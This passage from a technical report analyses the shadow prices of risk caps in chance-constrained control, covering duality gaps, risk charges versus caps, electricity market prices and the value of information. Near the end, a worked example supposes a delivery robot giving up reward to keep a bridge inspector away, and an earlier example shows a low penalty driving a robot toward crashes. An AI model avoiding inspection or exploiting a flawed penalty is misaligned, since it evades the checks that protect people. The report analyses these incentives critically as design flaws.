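These inequalities make W at each point at least as large as the total the best policy can achieve from there. W's value at the start is therefore an upper bound on V(δ), and the program finds the λ that minimizes this bound.

The first program minimizes only the starting value, so it may leave W too high in other states, and a controller that used those values could choose bad actions. A second linear program therefore fixes λ and minimizes the values in all states together. The method then mixes the lowest-cost and the safest of the policies that are optimal for this λ to meet the cap.

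Besides the earlier conditions on actions and costs, the proof requires a policy with finite cost and a probability of harm strictly below the cap. The second program must also give weight to every set of states that the system has a positive probability of entering. With a third value for b, the method can handle tasks in which the system must reach a target.

Schmid and colleagues tested the method on a vehicle that is penalized for its speed over 15 steps. The vehicle's position and actions are continuous, so they used an approximation with an 11 × 11 grid of positions and 12 actions.

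| Task | Required success | Success on the grid | Success in continuous simulation | Cost on the grid | Cost of the safest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the safe area | 90% | 90.00% | 86.35% | 3.63 | 11.87 |
| Reach a target | 60% | 60.00% | 55.81% | 12.55 | 24.87 |
| Reach a target safely | 25% | 25.00% | 23.40% | 9.51 | 12.20 |

Accepting 90% safety instead of the highest attainable 94.7% cut the cost of staying in the safe area by more than two-thirds. But the solution was exact only for the grid, and in the continuous simulation the probability of leaving the safe area was 13.65%, well above the 10% cap. An error in the model affects both the policy and its shadow price, no matter how precisely the program solves the model.

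### Estimating the price from simulated paths

Grids also become impractical when the state has many dimensions. With 100 values per dimension, the grid for a vehicle whose state is described by five numbers has ten billion points. In *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2025) use simulated paths instead of a grid for systems that change continuously in time.

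In their problem, a run ends as soon as the system leaves the safe set, and later costs don't count. The penalty λ is simply a cost of ending the run there, so the controller doesn't need to remember an earlier breach. They prove that there is no duality gap under three assumptions:

- Random disturbances act on the system only through the same channels as the controls, and control is cheaper in directions with more noise, in a fixed proportion.
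- Some policy has a harm probability strictly below the cap.
- The harm probability of the best policy changes continuously with λ.

The first assumption is restrictive for systems with disturbances that the controls cannot directly counteract. Patil and colleagues expect the third assumption to hold under mild conditions but leave the proof to future work. The third assumption fails in the Mars landing problem, where the best landing site changes abruptly.

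Under the first assumption, the *path-integral* method calculates the best policy's harm probability without constructing the policy. It simulates many paths of the system with no control and gives each path the weight exp(−S/c). Here S is the path's cost, including λ if the path ends in harm but not the cost of control, and c is the fixed proportion from the first assumption. The harm probability is the harmful paths' share of the total weight. The same weighted paths also give the best control at the current moment.

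Suppose that 10% of the uncontrolled paths end in harm and that all paths have the same cost apart from λ. If λ = 3c, each harmful path is weighted by exp(−3), about 0.05, relative to a safe one. The harm probability under the best control is then 0.1 × 0.05/(0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9), or about 0.55%. For a 1% cap, the right price is about 2.4c.

The algorithm first checks whether the cap is slack at a price of zero. If not, it picks a starting price and repeats the update

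λ ← λ + γ(P − δ),

where γ is a step size. This is the proportional price adjustment from the market for risk, with the estimated harm probability as demand and the cap as supply. The algorithm stops when the two differ by less than a chosen tolerance. Such *dual ascent* uses the size of the error, whereas bisection uses only its sign. Ono and colleagues avoided general methods of this type because they can need around 1/ε² rounds to bring the error down to ε, compared with about log₂(1/ε) for bisection. For an error of 0.001, that is a million rounds against ten, although smooth problems usually need far fewer than a million.

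*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, 2025) describes a simulated robot that has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle or the outer boundary. Patil sampled 100,000 paths, with a step size of 0.1 and a tolerance of one percentage point. That tolerance is adequate only for loose caps, because under a 0.1% cap, a policy with a 1% probability of harm would pass. The computed price also sometimes rose as the cap loosened, which should never happen and which Patil attributes to numerical errors.

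The robot example also shows that too low a price can encourage crashes. With λ at 0.05, the best control pushed the robot towards the obstacle or the boundary from most of the safe area, because a crash added a penalty of only 0.05 and ended the run, avoiding all further running costs. Ending the run at the first breach removes the need to consider how the controller behaves afterwards, but it can favour an early breach.

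The price falls slowly under a strict cap. An estimated harm probability can't be below zero, so each round can lower the price by at most γδ. With γ at 0.1 and a 0.1% cap, correcting a price that is 0.01 too high takes at least 100 rounds. The probability of rare harm is also hard to estimate. In a sample of 100,000 paths drawn directly from a policy with a 0.01% harm probability, only about ten would end in harm, and the estimate would typically be off by about a third. Sampling uncontrolled paths produces more examples of harm, but a few paths with large weights can then dominate the estimate.

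## When the price is missing, zero or misleading

The methods for computing λ return a number even when it is far from the value of loosening the cap. The price of a cap is λ only if the frontier has a slope at that cap and the method finds it. Indivisible plans, jumps in the harm probability and nearly flat stretches of the probability curve can each prevent this.

### A gap between plans

Suppose a system has to pick plan A, B or C outright under a 2% cap. It picks B, which has a reward of 16 and a harm probability of 1%, so half of the allowance goes unused. The highest Lagrangian score of any plan is an upper bound on the reward, and the best multiplier makes this bound as low as possible:

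| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| 133.3 | 12.67 | 17.33 | 17.33 | 17.33 |
| 200 | 14 | 18 | 16 | 18 |

The lowest bound is 17.33, but no permitted plan has a reward above 16, so the duality gap is 1.33. Complementary slackness would require λ times the unused allowance to be zero, but here it is 133.3 × 0.01, which is also 1.33.

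The two numbers agree for a reason. Let D be the lowest bound, λ the multiplier that gives it, and π* the best permitted plan. Then

D − J(π*) = λ[δ − P(π*)] + s,

where s is the amount by which the Lagrangian score of π* falls short of the highest score, D. Plan B ties with C for the highest score, so s is zero and the unused allowance accounts for the whole gap.

The multiplier also gives the wrong value for a change in the cap. The frontier is flat at 16 from 1% up to 4%, so loosening a 2% cap slightly adds nothing, although a λ of 133.3 implies a gain of 1.33 per percentage point. At a cap of 3.9%, the same multiplier understates the gain from moving to 4%. It implies a gain of 0.13, but the reward jumps by 4. The global bound from the discussion of prices doesn't apply here because it assumes that there is no gap.

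### The response space

In *Parametric Stochastic Programming with One Chance Constraint*, Greenberg, Watson and Woodruff (2021) study this problem for a finite list of scenarios with known probabilities. The planner chooses which scenarios the plan must handle and accepts failure in the others. With n scenarios there are only 2ⁿ possible choices, so the probability of success changes in jumps.

They plot each choice as a point, with its probability of success on one axis and its lowest possible cost on the other. They call this picture the *response space*, adapting an idea from Hugh Everett, who also introduced the word "gap". If reward is plotted against harm probability instead, plans with equal Lagrangian scores lie on a straight line with slope λ. Maximizing the Lagrangian means sliding this line upwards until it touches only the outermost points. No multiplier can therefore select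 a point below the *envelope*, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above every point. The envelope is also the frontier the system would have if it could mix plans.

The caps between two neighbouring corners of the envelope form a *gap region*. The best multiplier there is unique and equals the slope of the line between the corners L and U:

λ = (J_U − J_L)/(P_U − P_L).

For plans B and C, this is the familiar 133.3 at every cap between 1% and 4%.

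Greenberg and colleagues find this slope by *tangential approximation*. For the three plans and a 2% cap, the search goes as follows:

1. Start with the safest plan, A, and the plan with the highest reward, C. The line between them has a slope of 10/0.04 = 250.
2. Maximize J − λP at λ = 250. A and C both score 10, but B scores 13.5, so B is a new corner.
3. B's harm probability is below the cap, so B replaces A. The line from B to C has a slope of 133.3.
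4. Maximize again at λ = 133.3. B and C tie, and no plan beats them, so the search ends.

Bisection may approach 133.3 forever without confirming that no other corner lies between B and C. The tangential search confirms this in a finite number of steps. Greenberg and colleagues extend the search to the whole envelope and prove that the extended search solves the fewest possible Lagrangian problems, which is useful because a single problem can take more than an hour in their applications.

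Some good plans lie inside gap regions, so a planner can use the whole allowance for failure and still face a duality gap. In one of the paper's examples, with five scenarios, a gap region runs from a reliability of 85%, at a cost of 80, to a reliability of 92%, at a cost of 110. If the required reliability is 88%, which is a 12% cap on failure, the search finds only the plan that costs 110. Another plan has a reliability of exactly 88% and costs 100. It uses the whole allowance, so λ times the unused allowance is zero. But the line between the two corners passes through a cost of 92.9 at 88%, which leaves a gap of 7.1, all of it from the term s.

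Greenberg and colleagues look for such plans by starting from a corner and changing which scenarios the plan has to handle. The basic version of their search changes only the scenarios on which the two corners differ. In this example the corners differ on one scenario, so the search moves from one corner to the other and finds nothing in between. A looser version finds the plan that costs 100 but misses another that costs 90 and has a reliability of 87%.

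### When the right price selects the wrong plan

A duality gap can also appear when plans vary continuously. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on constraints in machine learning, give a simple example. They minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit. If 1 − cos x is the reward and sin x the harm probability, the frontier is

V(δ) = 1 − √(1 − δ²),

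which gets steeper as the cap loosens. Under a 60% cap, the best plan has a reward of 0.2 and uses the whole allowance. The frontier's slope is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and this is also the multiplier in the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions.

The price of 0.75 is correct for small changes to the cap, but a system that maximizes J − 0.75P does not choose the best plan under the cap. That plan scores −0.25, the lowest score of any plan, while the harmless plan scores 0 and the plan that is certain to cause harm scores 0.25. No other price makes the system choose the best plan under the cap either. The system chooses certain harm at prices below 1 and no harm at prices above 1, and those two plans tie at exactly 1.

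The multiplier that gives the lowest upper bound is 1, the slope of the envelope. The bound is 0.6, three times the attainable reward. A problem with a duality gap can thus have two different multipliers, the slope of the frontier and the slope of the envelope. A program that improves a plan by small steps searches for the frontier's slope, while one that solves the Lagrangian problem exactly at each trial multiplier approaches the envelope's slope.

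### A limit that matters but has a price of zero

Andrieu and colleagues describe an investor who borrows one unit of capital at 15% interest. The investor can put u into a secure asset that returns 20% and v into a risky asset that returns 40% on average. The rest, x, pays for consumption, which is worth 2x − x²/2. The reward is the value of consumption plus the expected final capital, and harm means ending with less than the 1.15 owed. The risky asset's return can be as low as −260%, so the investor can lose more than v.

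With no cap, the investor puts 0.4 into the risky asset and consumes the rest. The reward is 1.58, but the probability of default is 89%. Solving the problem at several caps, with the figures from the paper, gives:

| Cap on default | Secure asset u | Risky asset v | Default probability | Reward | Price λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.958 | 0 | 0% | 1.232 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.592 | 0.408 | 40% | 1.282 | 2.18 |
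| 50% | 0 | 0.821 | 50% | 1.491 | 0.79 |
| 76% | 0 | 0.504 | 76% | 1.575 | 0.088 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.400 | 89% | 1.580 | 0 |

Andrieu and colleagues plot the lowest cost against the required probability of repayment. The curve is convex up to 57%, concave from there to 65%, and constant above that. The constant part corresponds to caps below about 35% on the probability of not repaying, where the investor avoids the risky asset altogether.

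The price is zero at both ends of the table. It is zero for the 90% cap because that cap has no effect on the investor. The 30% cap changes the whole portfolio and lowers the reward by 0.348, but its price is also zero because loosening it to 31% would not raise the reward.

The cause is a jump in the probability of default. An investor who holds only the secure asset is certain either to repay or to default, depending on whether u is at least 0.958. At 0.958, adding a tiny amount of the risky asset raises the default probability from 0 to 12%, which is the probability that the asset loses more than the whole stake. It also lowers the reward, because a marginal unit of consumption is worth 1.96 and the risky asset returns only 1.40. Moving money out of the secure asset as well can raise the reward, but only if the cap allows a default probability of about 34%, so under a 30% cap the investor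 keeps the default probability at 0.

The price measures only the frontier's slope at the current cap. The total reward lost to the cap is the sum of the slopes at all looser caps:

V(1) − V(δ) = ∫ V′(t) dt, from t = δ to t = 1.

Here the slope is zero from 30% to about 34% and positive from there to 89%, and it adds up to 0.348 over the whole range. A shadow price of zero therefore doesn't show that a cap causes no loss.

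This is consistent with the mixing argument, which applies only if the system may choose between plans at random. If the investor may randomize, the best policy under the 30% cap puts about 0.745 into the risky asset with probability 55% and otherwise holds only the secure asset. The risky plan has a default probability of 54%, so the average across both plans is 30%. The reward rises from 1.232 to 1.39, and the shadow price is 0.53 instead of zero.

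### A multiplier that grows without limit

A computed multiplier can also be far too high. Andrieu and colleagues show this with the cable-load problem described earlier, where the cable's strength has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Under a 30% cap, the best load is −2.05 and the multiplier is 0.878.

Consider a gradient method that changes the load u and the multiplier λ together. In continuous time, its rules are

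du/dt = (1 − u) − λf(u) and dλ/dt = F(u) − 0.3.

The first rule moves the load towards its ideal value of 1, while the term λf(u) pushes it towards safety. The second rule raises λ as long as the harm probability, F(u), is above the cap.

Suppose the method starts at u = 1, where the cable is practically certain to break. The density f(u) there is only 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁹⁵, so a slightly smaller load would barely change the harm probability, and the push towards safety is practically zero for any realistic λ. The load stays at 1, so the cap stays violated and λ keeps rising. If each step adds a tenth of the excess harm probability, λ reaches 70,000 after a million steps, but the push is still only about 10⁻¹⁹⁰.

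The value 70,000 reflects only how long the method has been breaking the cap. Read as a shadow price, it would imply that a little more permitted risk was very valuable, although removing the cap entirely would save only 4.66. A method that compared all loads at each price would move away from u = 1 once λ passed about 5.2, because a load near −2.2 would then have a higher Lagrangian score.

Whether the gradient method succeeds depends on its starting point. Andrieu and colleagues map the combinations of u and λ from which it reaches the optimum and those from which λ diverges. They expect methods that estimate gradients from random samples to be even less reliable, since an unlucky sample can move them from the first region into the second.

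For a normal distribution, the logarithmic form of the constraint fixes this problem because it changes the push on the load to λf(u)/(1 − F(u)). At u = 1, f(u) and 1 − F(u) are both tiny, but their ratio is about 300, so even a small multiplier moves the load. Andrieu and colleagues know of this transformation but don't rely on it, because their method is meant for problems where the distribution is unknown.

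### Closing the gap by mixing

The most general way to close a duality gap is to choose between policies at random. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* does this for runs of fixed length. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) extends the result to runs that never end. Its proof mixes nearly optimal policies for two risk levels, so it works even if no policy attains the optimum.

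*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that there is no gap even for policies without random choices if the problem is *non-atomic*, meaning that no single state has a positive probability. The system can then base its choice on an irrelevant detail of its state, such as the last digit of a temperature reading, which works like a coin toss.

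Randomizing each action separately does not always close the duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) evaluates reward and constraint under the worst of several possible models of the world. In its example, a gap remains even when the policy can choose actions at random, but disappears when there is only one possible model.

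A larger drawback is that a mixed policy meets the cap only on average. Shen, Kübler and Zhou (2025), in *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments*, illustrate this with an employer and a worker who likes risk. The employer can pay at most 1. The worker values a payment c at c² and must receive a value of at least 0.8. The cheapest fixed payment is √0.8, or about 0.894. A lottery that pays 1 with probability 80% and nothing otherwise has the same value to the worker and costs 0.8 on average. But a worker who draws nothing gets no value, so the lottery works only if the worker can't leave after the draw. In a model of government taxation, the same kind of lottery breaks households' budget constraints, and Shen and colleagues conclude that it has no economic meaning there.

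Ramirez and colleagues get around the gap in their example without mixing. They adjust the multiplier while the plan is still changing, using a controller that responds to the current violation as well as accumulated past ones. When the response to the current violation is strong enough to damp the oscillations, the method finds the best plan at every limit they tested.

### Tracing the whole frontier

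A designer can also compute the frontier directly, without a multiplier. In *A stochastic approximation method for approximating the efficient frontier*, Kannan and Luedtke (2018) reverse the problem by fixing a minimum reward and looking for the plan with the lowest harm probability. Repeating this for a series of minimum rewards traces the frontier, including any parts below the envelope. For the three plans, raising the minimum reward from 16 to 16.1 raises the lowest harm probability from 1% to 4%, a jump that the multiplier of 133.3 conceals.

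Their method must also deal with vanishing gradients. They replace the jump between safe and harmful outcomes with a smooth curve, which they make steeper in stages. The curve's initial width matches the typical distance from the threshold at the starting point. For the cable at u = 1, that distance is 3, and the first curve has an average slope of about 0.07 instead of 10⁻¹⁹⁵. The method also draws new random samples at every step, because a fixed sample can create local optima that the real problem doesn't have.

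Kannan and Luedtke compared this with a method that draws a set of random scenarios and requires the plan to be safe in all of them. For a portfolio of 1,000 stocks whose exact frontier is known, their method took an average of 388 seconds to compute 26 points very close to it. The scenario method took 6,900 seconds to compute 1,000 points, and its plans could be improved in either reward or risk. In a harder problem with 100 constraints that all had to hold at once, their method took 6,742 seconds and the scenario method took 25,536, and their method again found the better frontier.

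However, the method guarantees only a point that small changes cannot improve. In a resource-planning problem, Kannan and Luedtke got a much better frontier when they first used extra computing time to find a good starting plan. A computed frontier can therefore lie below the true one, which makes its slopes unreliable as shadow prices. *Algorithms and Differential Game Representations for Exploring Nonconvex Pareto Fronts* (2026) recovered the parts of two curved frontiers that weighted sums miss, but those test problems had only two variables and no random events.

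For discrete distributions, some methods keep the multipliers and add information about the jumps. *Dual methods for probabilistic optimization problems* (Dentcheva, Lai and Ruszczyński, 2004) does this with *p-efficient points*. Suppose a company holds separate cash reserves for several uncertain bills and wants to cover all of them with probability p. A set of reserves is p-efficient if it achieves this and would no longer do so if any one reserve were smaller. The methods build a list of these points as they search. They find the exact optimum for distributions with a certain generalized concavity. For other distributions, they give upper and lower bounds and a nearly optimal plan, so some of the gap may remain.

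### Unused allowance is not caution

How often indivisible choices cause a duality gap in practice depends on the choice at the margin. Hübner (2025), in *Why Is the European Electricity Auction Often in Equilibrium?*, studies a daily auction that combines divisible bids with all-or-nothing ones. In a simple version, buyers need 5 units of electricity and each supplier can produce up to 2. The two cheapest suppliers produce 4 units together, so the third must produce 1. If the third supplier can produce only 0 or 2 units, there is a gap, and no price balances supply and demand. If it can produce any amount up to 2, there is no gap, even if all the other suppliers are indivisible.

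In data for 281 days in 2023, Hübner found no gap on more than 80% of days in Austria, Switzerland and Poland, while fewer than 20% of days had no gap in France, Germany and Great Britain. Countries with a larger share of divisible bids tended to have more days without a gap.

The delivery robot with four shortcuts is in the same position as these auctions. Its marginal choice under a 0.1% cap is the level crossing, and taking it half of the time brought the total saving to 36 minutes. If the robot must either always or never take the crossing, it never takes it, saves 30 minutes and leaves 0.03 percentage points of the cap unused. At 2 minutes per 0.01 percentage point, that unused allowance is worth the 6 minutes lost.

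The robot is no more or less careful in either case. The same is true of the system that picks plan B under a 2% cap and leaves one percentage point unused. If it gains a fourth option, plan F, with a reward of 16.5 and a harm probability of 2%, it will switch from B to F under the same objective and cap, doubling the probability of harm for half a unit more reward.

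## Comparing the price of risk with the cost of harm

A shadow price measures how much reward a little more permitted risk would bring. To judge whether a cap is too loose or too strict, the person who sets it also has to know what the harm would cost. Let H be that cost in units of reward, leaving out any part of it that J already counts. If the system uses its whole allowance, the net value of a cap is

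N(δ) = V(δ) − Hδ,

and the slope of N is λ − H wherever the frontier is smooth. If λ is above H, a slightly looser cap would add more reward than expected harm. If λ is below H, the last part of the allowance costs more than it brings. The cap is therefore right only where λ = H, or, at a kink in the frontier, where H lies between the slopes on the two sides.

Suppose that harm costs 500 in the three-plan example:

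| Cap δ | Reward V(δ) with mixing | Expected cost of harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1% | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| 2% | 17.33 | 10 | 7.33 |
| 4% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Under the 2% cap, the last percentage point of risk adds 1.33 units of reward and 5 units of expected harm, which is a net loss. The best cap is 1%, and it remains the best for any H between 133.3 and 600, so a rough estimate of H is enough here.

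A cap also implies a cost of harm. Someone who considers a 2% cap exactly right is acting as if harm cost 133.3, even if they have never put a number on it. If the same person sets a cap with a shadow price of 1,000 on another system that could cause the same harm, the two caps break the equal-price rule.

λ is a price per unit of *modelled* probability. If each extra percentage point in the model adds three in reality, the right comparison is between λ and 3H. H should also be the average cost of the outcomes that the extra allowance adds, which may be milder or worse than the harm the system already risks.

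### A comparison with the value of a statistical life

Governments publish values for one kind of harm, death. The *value of a statistical life* is the total amount people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death that together prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, reducing a person's risk of death by one in ten million is worth $1.42.

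If each centimetre of margin in the earlier cliff example now costs $1, the shadow price under a 0.01% cap is about $25,000. If going over the edge kills the vehicle's one passenger, the cost of harm, H, is $14.2 million, more than 500 times the shadow price, so the cap is far too loose.

The price reaches $14.2 million at a margin of 5.15 standard deviations, where the probability of death is about 1.3 in ten million. That margin is 14.3 centimetres larger than the one under the 0.01% cap and costs $14.30 more. The expected loss from a death falls from $1,420 to less than $2.

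The exact value of H has little effect on the vehicle's margin. The department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. With that value and the same cost per centimetre, the best cap would be about 2.1 in ten million, and the margin would shrink by less than a centimetre. The shape of the error distribution matters much more, because few vehicles have enough driving data to show whether errors are still normal five standard deviations from the mean.

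### Charging for risk

A designer who knows H could include it in the objective instead of using a cap. Ono and Williams list three ways to trade risk against performance: maximize performance minus a penalty for failure, cap the risk and maximize performance, or set a minimum performance and minimize the risk. They leave the choice to the operator but find the cap particularly useful for unlikely but severe harms such as loss of life.

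Let κ be a fixed charge that the designer sets per unit of harm probability. A designer can also combine the charge with a cap:

maximize J(π) − κP(π), subject to P(π) ≤ δ.

The best plan with harm probability p then scores V(p) − κp. Raising p increases this score as long as the frontier's slope is above κ. If the frontier is concave, the cap is therefore slack whenever κ exceeds the slope just below the cap.

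In the three-plan example, that slope is 133.3 at a 2% cap:

| Policy | Harm probability | Score at κ = 100 | Score at κ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1% | 15 | 14 |
| B with chance 2/3, C with chance 1/3 | 2% | 15.33 | 13.33 |
| C, which breaks the cap | 4% | 16 | 12 |

With a charge of 100, the system still uses its full 2% risk allowance. A charge of 200 lowers the risk to 1%, leaving half of the allowance unused.

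The charge also lowers the multiplier on the cap. Stationarity becomes ∇J − κ∇P = λ′∇P, so the new multiplier λ′ is λ − κ as long as the cap binds. At κ = 100, λ′ is 33.3. Comparing the price of risk with H requires adding κ back to λ′, because tightening the cap still reduces reward by 133.3 units per unit of probability.

### Why a charge of exactly λ may fail

It seems that a designer could replace the cap with a charge κ = λ and get the same plan. This works for the delivery robot under a 2% cap. With a charge of 4 per percentage point, its objective is 8x − x² − 4x, which peaks at speed 2, the speed it chose under the cap.

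It fails for the three plans. At κ = 133.3, plan B, plan C and every mixture of the two score the same, so the system has no reason to prefer the mixture with a 2% probability of harm to plan C, which has a 4% probability.

The robot's frontier is curved, so each price matches one level of risk. The frontier between B and C is straight, so all the plans along it tie at the same price. When there is a duality gap, the capped plan may not be among the plans that tie. A regulator who wants to replace a reliability requirement with a tax therefore can't simply set the tax equal to the multiplier.

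### What happens when rewards double

Caps and charges also react differently to change. Suppose every plan's reward doubles, to 20, 32 and 40, while the harm probabilities stay the same. The frontier's slopes also double, to 1,200 and 266.7.

| Rule | Risk before | Risk after | Price of risk before | Price of risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of 200, no cap | 1% | 4% | 200 | 200 |
| Cap of 2%, no charge | 2% | 2% | 133.3 | 266.7 |

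Under the charge, plan C now scores 32 and plan B scores 30, so the system chooses plan C and quadruples its risk, although nobody has changed its instructions. The cap holds the risk at 2%, and the cap's shadow price doubles.

Whether the extra risk is a mistake depends on H. If harm really costs 200, the charge gives the better result, a net value of 32 compared with 30.67 under the cap. If harm costs 500, the charge was too low from the start, and the net value is 20 compared with 24.67 under the cap. (All of this assumes that the rewards really doubled. If the designer merely switched to a unit half as large, κ and H would have to double as well.)

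McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Risk Modeling*, prefer the fixed charge. They discuss investment and farm planning, where risk usually means the variance of income. One can maximize expected income minus a coefficient times the variance, or minimize the variance for a required income. Both methods trace the same frontier, but analysts usually solve a model many times with different data, and an income that was sensible to require in one case may be unattainable in the next. The coefficient is more likely to stay valid because it reflects only the decision maker's attitude to risk. A cap on the probability of harm has the same weakness as a required income, since it may become impossible to meet when conditions change, whereas a charge doesn't rule out any plan.

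### Prices against quantities

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared the two instruments for regulating firms whose costs the regulator doesn't know exactly. The regulator either sets a price and lets the firm choose the quantity, or fixes the quantity directly. The firm learns its costs before it acts. Here, κ is the price, the cap is the quantity, and the designer is unsure how much reward a system can get from risk.

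Suppose that the delivery robot's reward is 10x − x² on busy days and 6x − x² on quiet days, that the two are equally common, and that a collision costs 4 per percentage point. The designer has to choose one rule for all days:

| Day | Speed under a charge of 4 | Net value | Speed under a 2% cap | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 3 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Quiet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

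Both rules give the same average risk. The charge does better because the robot takes more risk on the days when risk brings more reward.

Weitzman's formula gives the advantage of the charge over the cap as

σ²(b − h)/(2b²).

Here σ² is the variance of the marginal reward, b is how fast the marginal reward falls as risk increases, and h is how fast the marginal cost of harm rises. For the robot, σ² is 4, b is 2 and h is 0, so the advantage is 1, as in the table. If h were 3, the cap would be better by 0.5. A cap is better when a small excess of risk does disproportionate damage.

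For a single harm event with a fixed cost, the expected cost is exactly H times P, and h is zero. Weitzman's argument then implies that a designer who knows H should always charge for risk instead of capping it. A cap needs another justification, such as that the cost of each harm may rise with the frequency of harm. This could happen if a hospital can treat the victims of one accident but not of five at once.

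Or the designer may have a poor estimate of H, in which case a cap limits the damage. Plan E has a reward of 1,000 and is certain to cause harm. With a charge of 500, it scores 500 and beats every other plan. That is the right choice if harm costs 500, but if harm costs 5,000, the net loss is 4,000. With a 2% cap instead of a charge, the system follows E only 2% of the time, and the expected net loss is about 70. Weitzman's comparison doesn't cover this case, because it allows for uncertainty about the cost of harm but assumes that the regulator's estimate is right on average.

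### Prices in chance-constrained electricity markets

Electricity markets can have prices that follow from a chosen risk level. When wind power differs from its forecast, other generators have to make up the difference. In *A Chance-Constrained Stochastic Electricity Market*, Dvorkin (2019) designs a market in which each generator i covers a share αᵢ of the forecast error. The market operator chooses a small probability ε and requires each generator's output to stay below its maximum, and above its minimum, with probability at least 1 − ε.

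If forecast errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation S, this amounts to a safety margin. The generator's scheduled output must stay at least αᵢzS away from each limit, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds with probability ε. The chance constraint thus becomes an ordinary limit on capacity, and every price in the market is a multiplier on some ordinary constraint:

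| Price | Constraint it belongs to | How ε enters |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Scheduled production meets the demand left after forecast wind | Only through capacity limits that bind |
| Reserve | The generators' shares of the error add up to 1 | Directly, through the safety margins |
| Commitment | Each generator is on or off as in the best schedule | Only through capacity limits that bind |

Dvorkin proves that, at these prices, no generator can increase its profit by departing from the least-cost schedule. But none of these prices is a λ as this report defines it, because none is the price of changing ε. The reserve price is the cost of covering slightly more forecast error with ε held fixed.

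One can work out the missing price from the multipliers on the capacity limits. Let rᵢ be the sum of the multipliers on generator i's two limits, which measures the saving from one more unit of room. Raising ε slightly lowers z by 1/φ(z) times as much, and this narrows each margin. The saving per unit of ε is therefore

(S/φ(z)) × Σrᵢαᵢ.

This is the cliff vehicle's price, σ/φ(z), with the value of each generator's capacity in place of the value of the road.

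*Risk- and Variance-Aware Electricity Pricing* (Mieth, Kim and Dvorkin, 2019) computes prices for a standard 118-node test network with 11 added wind farms that supply about 28% of demand. One version of the model has chance constraints only on generator output, and the full version also has them on reactive power, voltages and line flows.

| Version | ε | Expected generation cost | Reserve price |
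|---|---|---|---|
| Generator output only | 10% | $91,107.33 | $8.72 |
| Generator output only | 1% | $91,107.71 | $9.74 |
| Full | 10% | $92,237.67 | $28.10 |
| Full | 1% | $93,744.95 | $25.93 |

In the full version, tightening ε from 10% to 1% costs $1,507, an average of $167 per percentage point, yet the reserve price falls. In the version that constrains only generator output, the same change costs 38 cents, and the reserve price rises by 12%. The reserve price therefore doesn't show how much a looser risk limit is worth. Mieth and colleagues also show that the reserve price stays positive when no generator limit binds, because covering errors still raises the average cost of generation. In that case, the price of ε in the output-only version would be zero.

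*Risk Trading in a Chance-Constrained Stochastic Electricity Market* (2020) adds a market in contracts that let participants trade their exposure to different ranges of forecast error. The paper calls the prices of these contracts risk prices, but each is the multiplier on the condition that the contract market clears. Each price depends on how the participants judge the risks and how finely the market divides the range of errors.

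An operator can't directly compare the price of ε with the cost of harm, because ε applies to each limit separately and exceeding a limit does not necessarily cause a blackout. Dvorkin suggests using simulations to choose ε so that the whole system meets a reliability standard, such as a cap on expected undelivered energy.

### When free information lowers the reward

In ordinary decision theory, free information never makes decision makers worse off on average, because they can ignore it. The *expected value of perfect information* is the gain in expected reward from learning the truth before acting. The *expected value of sample information* is the gain from learning the result of an imperfect test. Neither can be negative, and perfect information is worth at least as much as the test. But Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example with a chance constraint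 in which both values are negative and perfect information is worth less than the test.

For example, the delivery robot can cross an old bridge for a reward of 10 or take a detour for a reward of 4. The bridge has a 2% chance of being too weak, in which case crossing it causes harm. The cap limits the probability of harm to 2%, given what the robot knows when it chooses. A partial inspection finds half of all weak bridges and never reports a sound one as weak.

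| Information | Expected reward | Value of the information | Harm probability | Reward minus 200 × harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 2% | 6 |
| Partial inspection | 9.94 | −0.06 | 1% | 7.94 |
| Perfect inspection | 9.88 | −0.12 | 0% | 9.88 |

Without an inspection, the robot is allowed to cross the bridge. If an inspector finds the bridge weak, the robot has to take the detour and loses 6 units of reward. A robot that maximizes J under this cap would give up as much as 0.12 units of reward to keep the inspector away.

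The paradox disappears when the objective includes the cost of harm. If that cost is 200, the partial inspection is worth 1.94 and the perfect one 3.88, as shown in the last column. Information has a negative value under the cap here because J leaves out the accidents that information prevents. The value can also be positive under the cap. If the bridge were weak with probability 3%, the cap would rule out crossing without an inspection, and a robot that can't randomize would earn 4 without information and 9.82 with a perfect inspection.

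The timing of the cap also matters. If the 2% applies before the inspection, averaged over all possible findings, the robot is allowed to cross regardless of what the inspector reports. Information then can't lower the robot's reward, but like the rover in the tunnel with rocks, the robot might drive onto a bridge even after the inspector finds that it will collapse. Ho and colleagues address this by imposing the limit again later in the run, but doing so gives information a negative value. A designer who uses only a cap has to accept one of these problems.

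*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds the same mechanism in a different setting, where a cautious agent has a range of probabilities and judges each action by the worst of them. Free information can't hurt this agent as long as the agent may follow a policy that ignores it. If the rules exclude such policies, the information can have negative value. In the bridge example, a cap that applies after the inspection excludes the policy "always cross".

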